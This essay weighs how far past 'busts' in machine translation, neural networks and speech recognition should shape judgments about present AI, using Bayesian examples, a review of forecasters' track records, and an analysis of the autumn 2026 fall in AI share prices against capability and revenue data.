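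Some decisions had little to do with unlucky results. Minsky and Papert proved their theorems about one-layer perceptrons, so more trials would not overturn them. ARPA ended its speech program just after Harpy had succeeded in meeting the program's targets.

### What three successes leave out

People retell these three stories because the fields recovered. Anyone who collects only stories of dismissed fields that later succeeded will find a success rate of 100 percent, whatever the true rate is. To measure the true rate, a historian would have to list every field that experts had written off by, say, 1976, without looking at what happened next, and then count the recoveries. The three stories would be the same whether three in ten of those fields recovered or three in a thousand.

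We cannot work out what share of abandoned fields are good from the hot stove effect alone, because the share also depends on how many fields were good to begin with. If funders apply the rule above to 100 good fields and 100 bad ones, they drop 69 of the good fields and all of the bad ones, so about 41 percent of the abandoned fields are good. If only one field in ten is good at the start, the share is about 7 percent.

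Some dismissed fields stay dismissed after a second look. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Other laboratories could not repeat it, and most scientists concluded that the claim was wrong. From 2015 Google paid about 30 researchers to try again, because the field might have been abandoned too early. In 2019 Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of the effect. Trying again was still a sensible way to guard against the hot stove effect.

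The three cases also share causes, so they are closer to one story about computing than to three separate tests of whether experts give up too easily. John Pierce played a large part in writing off two of the fields, and the same group at IBM revived two of them. Neural networks later took over both of the fields IBM revived, and cheaper computing and digital data helped all three. The cases are a better guide to fields held back by a shortage of computing or data than to fields such as cold fusion, where the doubt is whether the effect exists at all.

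Still, the three histories do disprove the claim that every field that disappoints its early backers is hopeless, because one counterexample is enough.

### How far a bust should move an estimate

A bust should lower an estimate to the extent that busts are more common among fields that fail than among fields that succeed. Suppose that 30 percent of promising fields eventually succeed. Suppose also that 60 percent of the eventual successes go through a bust at some point, and 90 percent of the eventual failures do. These numbers are invented too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a field will succeed, given that it has had a bust, is

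0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.81 ≈ 0.22

The bust should lower the estimate from 30 percent to about 22 percent. A funder who lowers it to 5 percent is assuming that busts are about eight times as common among failures as among successes. If 90 percent of failures have a bust, that assumption holds only if about 11 percent of successes have one.

The same bust can be much stronger evidence about when a field will succeed. Suppose 10 of the 30 successful fields succeed early and 20 succeed late, and busts are rare in the early group and common in the late group.

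| Outcome | Fields out of 100 | Fields with a bust | Chance after a bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early success | 10 | 2 | 2% |
| Late success | 20 | 16 | 20% |
| No success | 70 | 63 | 78% |

After a bust, the chance of early success drops from 10 percent to about 2 percent, while the chance of late success stays at about 20 percent. An enthusiast who becomes skeptical about early success has read the evidence correctly, but concluding that the goal is out of reach goes too far.

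The three histories cannot be used to estimate the 60 percent in this example either, because people picked them for having both a bust and a success. A better estimate would come from a list of successful technologies chosen without regard to whether they had a bust.

How much a bust reveals about a method also depends on its cause. Bernard Widrow's repeated failures to train networks with two adjustable layers were direct evidence about the method. When an agency cuts a program because its own budget has shrunk, the cut is almost no evidence about whether the research could succeed.

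### Opposite lessons for present AI

Writers on today's AI draw opposite lessons from this history. Some argue that people should discount today's doubters, since the experts who dismissed these fields were wrong. Others would discount today's promises because past enthusiasts promised too much.

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and error), made a well-known case against the doubters in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods that could use more computing had repeatedly outperformed those programs. His examples include speech recognition and recognizing objects in pictures. If he is right, a method's apparent crudeness or lack of understanding is a poor objection to it, since Pierce and the 1988 reviewer said much the same of methods that later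 worked.

Sutton's essay gets one historical detail wrong by counting the ARPA speech program of the 1970s as a victory for statistical methods. The system that met the program's targets, Harpy, relied partly on hand-written rules, and statistical methods won later. Sutton's general point has held up well since 2019, because systems trained on more data with more computing have kept improving. But it does not show which method will succeed. Sutton himself has since argued that large language models are the wrong route to general intelligence, because they learn from human text instead of from their own experience.

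The journalist Dylan Matthews argues from a more personal error. In 2015 he was skeptical of people devoting their careers to AI and its dangers. *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026) lists some who went on to found important companies and research fields, and he writes that their bet succeeded more than he could have imagined. His best point is that he had dismissed forecasts for sounding wild, and that this proved to be a bad way to judge them. He doesn't conclude that he should have adopted their exact view of the dangers.

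His list has the same problem as the three histories, since he remembers the people who turned out to be right. People who built their careers on some other wild-sounding technology in 2015 and were wrong would not be on it. Being right about how fast AI would improve is also different from being right about its dangers. ALPAC, Minsky and Papert, and Pierce were arguing about whether machines could do certain tasks and whether the work was worth paying for, so we can learn very little from their mistakes about whether a capable system would be safe.

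The simpler rule Luu uses in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* is that people who call something impossible while it is already happening are probably wrong. It needs no historical analogy, but it applies only to what machines can already do.

Other writers reject the analogy because translation and speech recognition are narrow tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), citing what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that success with a simple system is a first step toward a generally intelligent one. On this view, the three recoveries show that narrow goals can be reached after a false start, but general intelligence may be a different sort of goal. The argument was stronger when each task needed its own system, but large language models now translate, write software and prove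 theorems.

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concluded that Dreyfus's 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* was largely correct in its criticisms of 1960s methods, and for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected to find it unconvincing. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic techniques of the day. Bar-Hillel had made the same mistake when he extended a claim about one method to every "imaginable program".

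The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, also makes a claim about a method. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, reports his view that language models would never deliver what companies had promised from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. One such agent had spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a website. Marcus allows that some future kind of AI may do better. The recovery of machine translation therefore does not refute him, since critics of the old translation methods were right that those methods would not produce high-quality translation. The relevant evidence against his claim is that agents built on language models have improved a great deal since 2025.

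### The enthusiasts' dates

The early enthusiasts' predictions were decades too early. Leon Dostert expected machine translation within three to five years, and it took more than forty. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, which also took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would design ever better machines, in an "explosion" of scientific progress. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. If these histories are a reason to discount the doubters, they are equally a reason to discount forecasters who give early dates.

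The right size for that discount is less clear, because some of the best-known forecasts are exaggerated in the retelling. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky denied saying it, colleagues called other quotations in the article imaginary, and its author got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Simon forecast in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he also discussed the jobs in which people would keep an advantage.

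The field was also more divided than its famous forecasters. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. The first two groups were too early, but together they were not much larger than the third.

Muehlhauser tested the view that AI has been repeatedly overhyped and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic. He found one clear period of exaggerated hopes for general machine intelligence, from 1956 to about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems for narrow uses. If he is right, people who speak of repeated failures are counting a single failure of that kind more than once, which is weak evidence for a general rule about AI forecasts.

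Forecasters may have overcorrected after that failure. One collection of published forecasts has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. The collection is a biased sample, as Muehlhauser notes, with about 70 percent of its forecasts coming from three groups of people, so it may omit other predictions. But he found the same scarcity in histories of the field. This resembles the hot stove effect, because researchers who had been embarrassed by their predicted dates apparently stopped giving dates instead of giving later ones.

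Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, doubted the existing methods and the predicted dates without ruling out success. In 1963 he called the results of machine translation mediocre and thought that first-rate translation would need some primitive notion of meaning, which might take a long time. He considered the brain-like approach to AI important, but thought it unlikely to achieve anything dramatic for ten or twenty years without a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He had also suggested, at a panel discussion in 1961, that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which no single part has a simple function of its own, a fair description of a neural network with hidden layers.

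Today's forecasters have a mixed record. In May 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects because he had expected it to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then (Fortune, 2026). In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote a widely read scenario of AI takeover, published a forecast of the next five years. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, judges it "frighteningly accurate", but one accurate forecast picked out afterwards is weak evidence about forecasters in general. In 2022, Luu reviewed many predictions by well-known futurists and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that many old forecasts are too vague to score.

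Forecasters may have overcorrected within a single year. According to Wiblin (2026), forecasts of how long AI would take to transform the world became much shorter in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first models trained to reason step by step. In the second half of the year, they became longer than they had been before those models existed. One reason, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), was that the models became much better at mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but this skill did not carry over to tasks such as booking a flight.

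That was a good reason to give up the extra optimism of early 2025. It was a weaker reason to become more pessimistic than before, because the models had still improved at mathematics and coding. But forecasters who had already been counting on reasoning skills to carry over could reasonably end up more pessimistic than they started when that didn't happen.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

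Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value in one day (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). On 25 November it was briefly 20 percent below its record close (Reuters, *Nasdaq sinks about 4%*, 2026). If the fall becomes a lasting bust, people will probably cite it as proof that AI has failed, so it matters which kind of failure a bust would be evidence of.

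Most of the causes Reuters listed have little to do with the models' abilities. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centers, which many communities oppose. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the capacity expected in 2028. Higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller data center companies to borrow. Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, had problems including a scandal around its chief executive and suspicions that its chips had been diverted to China.

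A rise in interest rates can lower a share price without any change in the technology. If investors expect a company to earn $1 a share every year forever and want a return of 8 percent, the share is worth $1 ÷ 0.08 = $12.50. If rates rise and they want 10 percent instead, it is worth $10. The price has fallen by a fifth, although expected earnings are the same.

In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) calls the fall a verdict on how companies finance AI. Most of the largest cloud computing companies now spend more cash than they bring in and borrow to cover the difference. Croucher compares this with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies built networks faster than demand grew. Many went bankrupt, but demand for the networks eventually caught up. The comparison shows that investors can lose heavily on a technology that succeeds. It has the same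 weakness as the three histories, because Croucher chose a boom whose technology survived.

In *The AI Bubble*, the economist Baker (2026) welcomes the fall and also describes it as a failure of pricing, because a bubble sends money to the wrong places. On this reading, the companies' critics could be right about the spending and still have no evidence against the technology. Cahn (2026) makes the same distinction in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, though he invests in young AI companies and so has an interest in making it.

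Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, makes the best case for drawing broader conclusions from the crash. He had warned since 2023 that companies using similar methods and data would have no lasting advantage over one another, so competition would push down prices and leave little profit. He also thought the models were too unreliable to earn a return on the money invested in them. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. The crash supports his first argument better than his second. Users benefit from the same falling prices that hurt sellers, so a company can lose money on a product because rivals offer one that is just as good.

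Some of the news was about demand. OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The response to its latest model, GPT-6.2, had been muted. The revenue figures support near-term skepticism better than the share prices do, because they measure what customers will pay. But they cover two months at one company, and some customers may have gone to competitors.

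Measured capabilities rose in the same months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index, and its newsletter of 11 November gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The exact gap is uncertain, because Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had earlier put Astra at 166. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out on 20 November, at the end of a week in which the Nasdaq fell 10 percent.

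Capability and revenue can diverge because many customers don't need the hardest tasks done. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found Fable 5.2 no better than a cheaper model for most everyday purposes, but far better for difficult or very long tasks. High test scores also don't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own office, and none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it sets for employees.

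The crash is therefore evidence against forecasts of quick profits, but only weak evidence that the methods have failed. In 1966 ALPAC judged that machine translation was not worth what agencies were paying, and many people took this to mean that machines could not translate. The hot stove effect should be weaker now than it was then. A translation group that lost its government grant usually had no customers, while companies with billions of dollars in sales can keep experimenting after investors lose interest, though probably on a smaller scale.

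The evidence would count against the method if new models cost more to train but scored no higher, or if they topped the tests year after year and still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. The first did not happen in the autumn of 2026. Hong's result is consistent with the second, but one round of tests cannot show whether the gap is closing.
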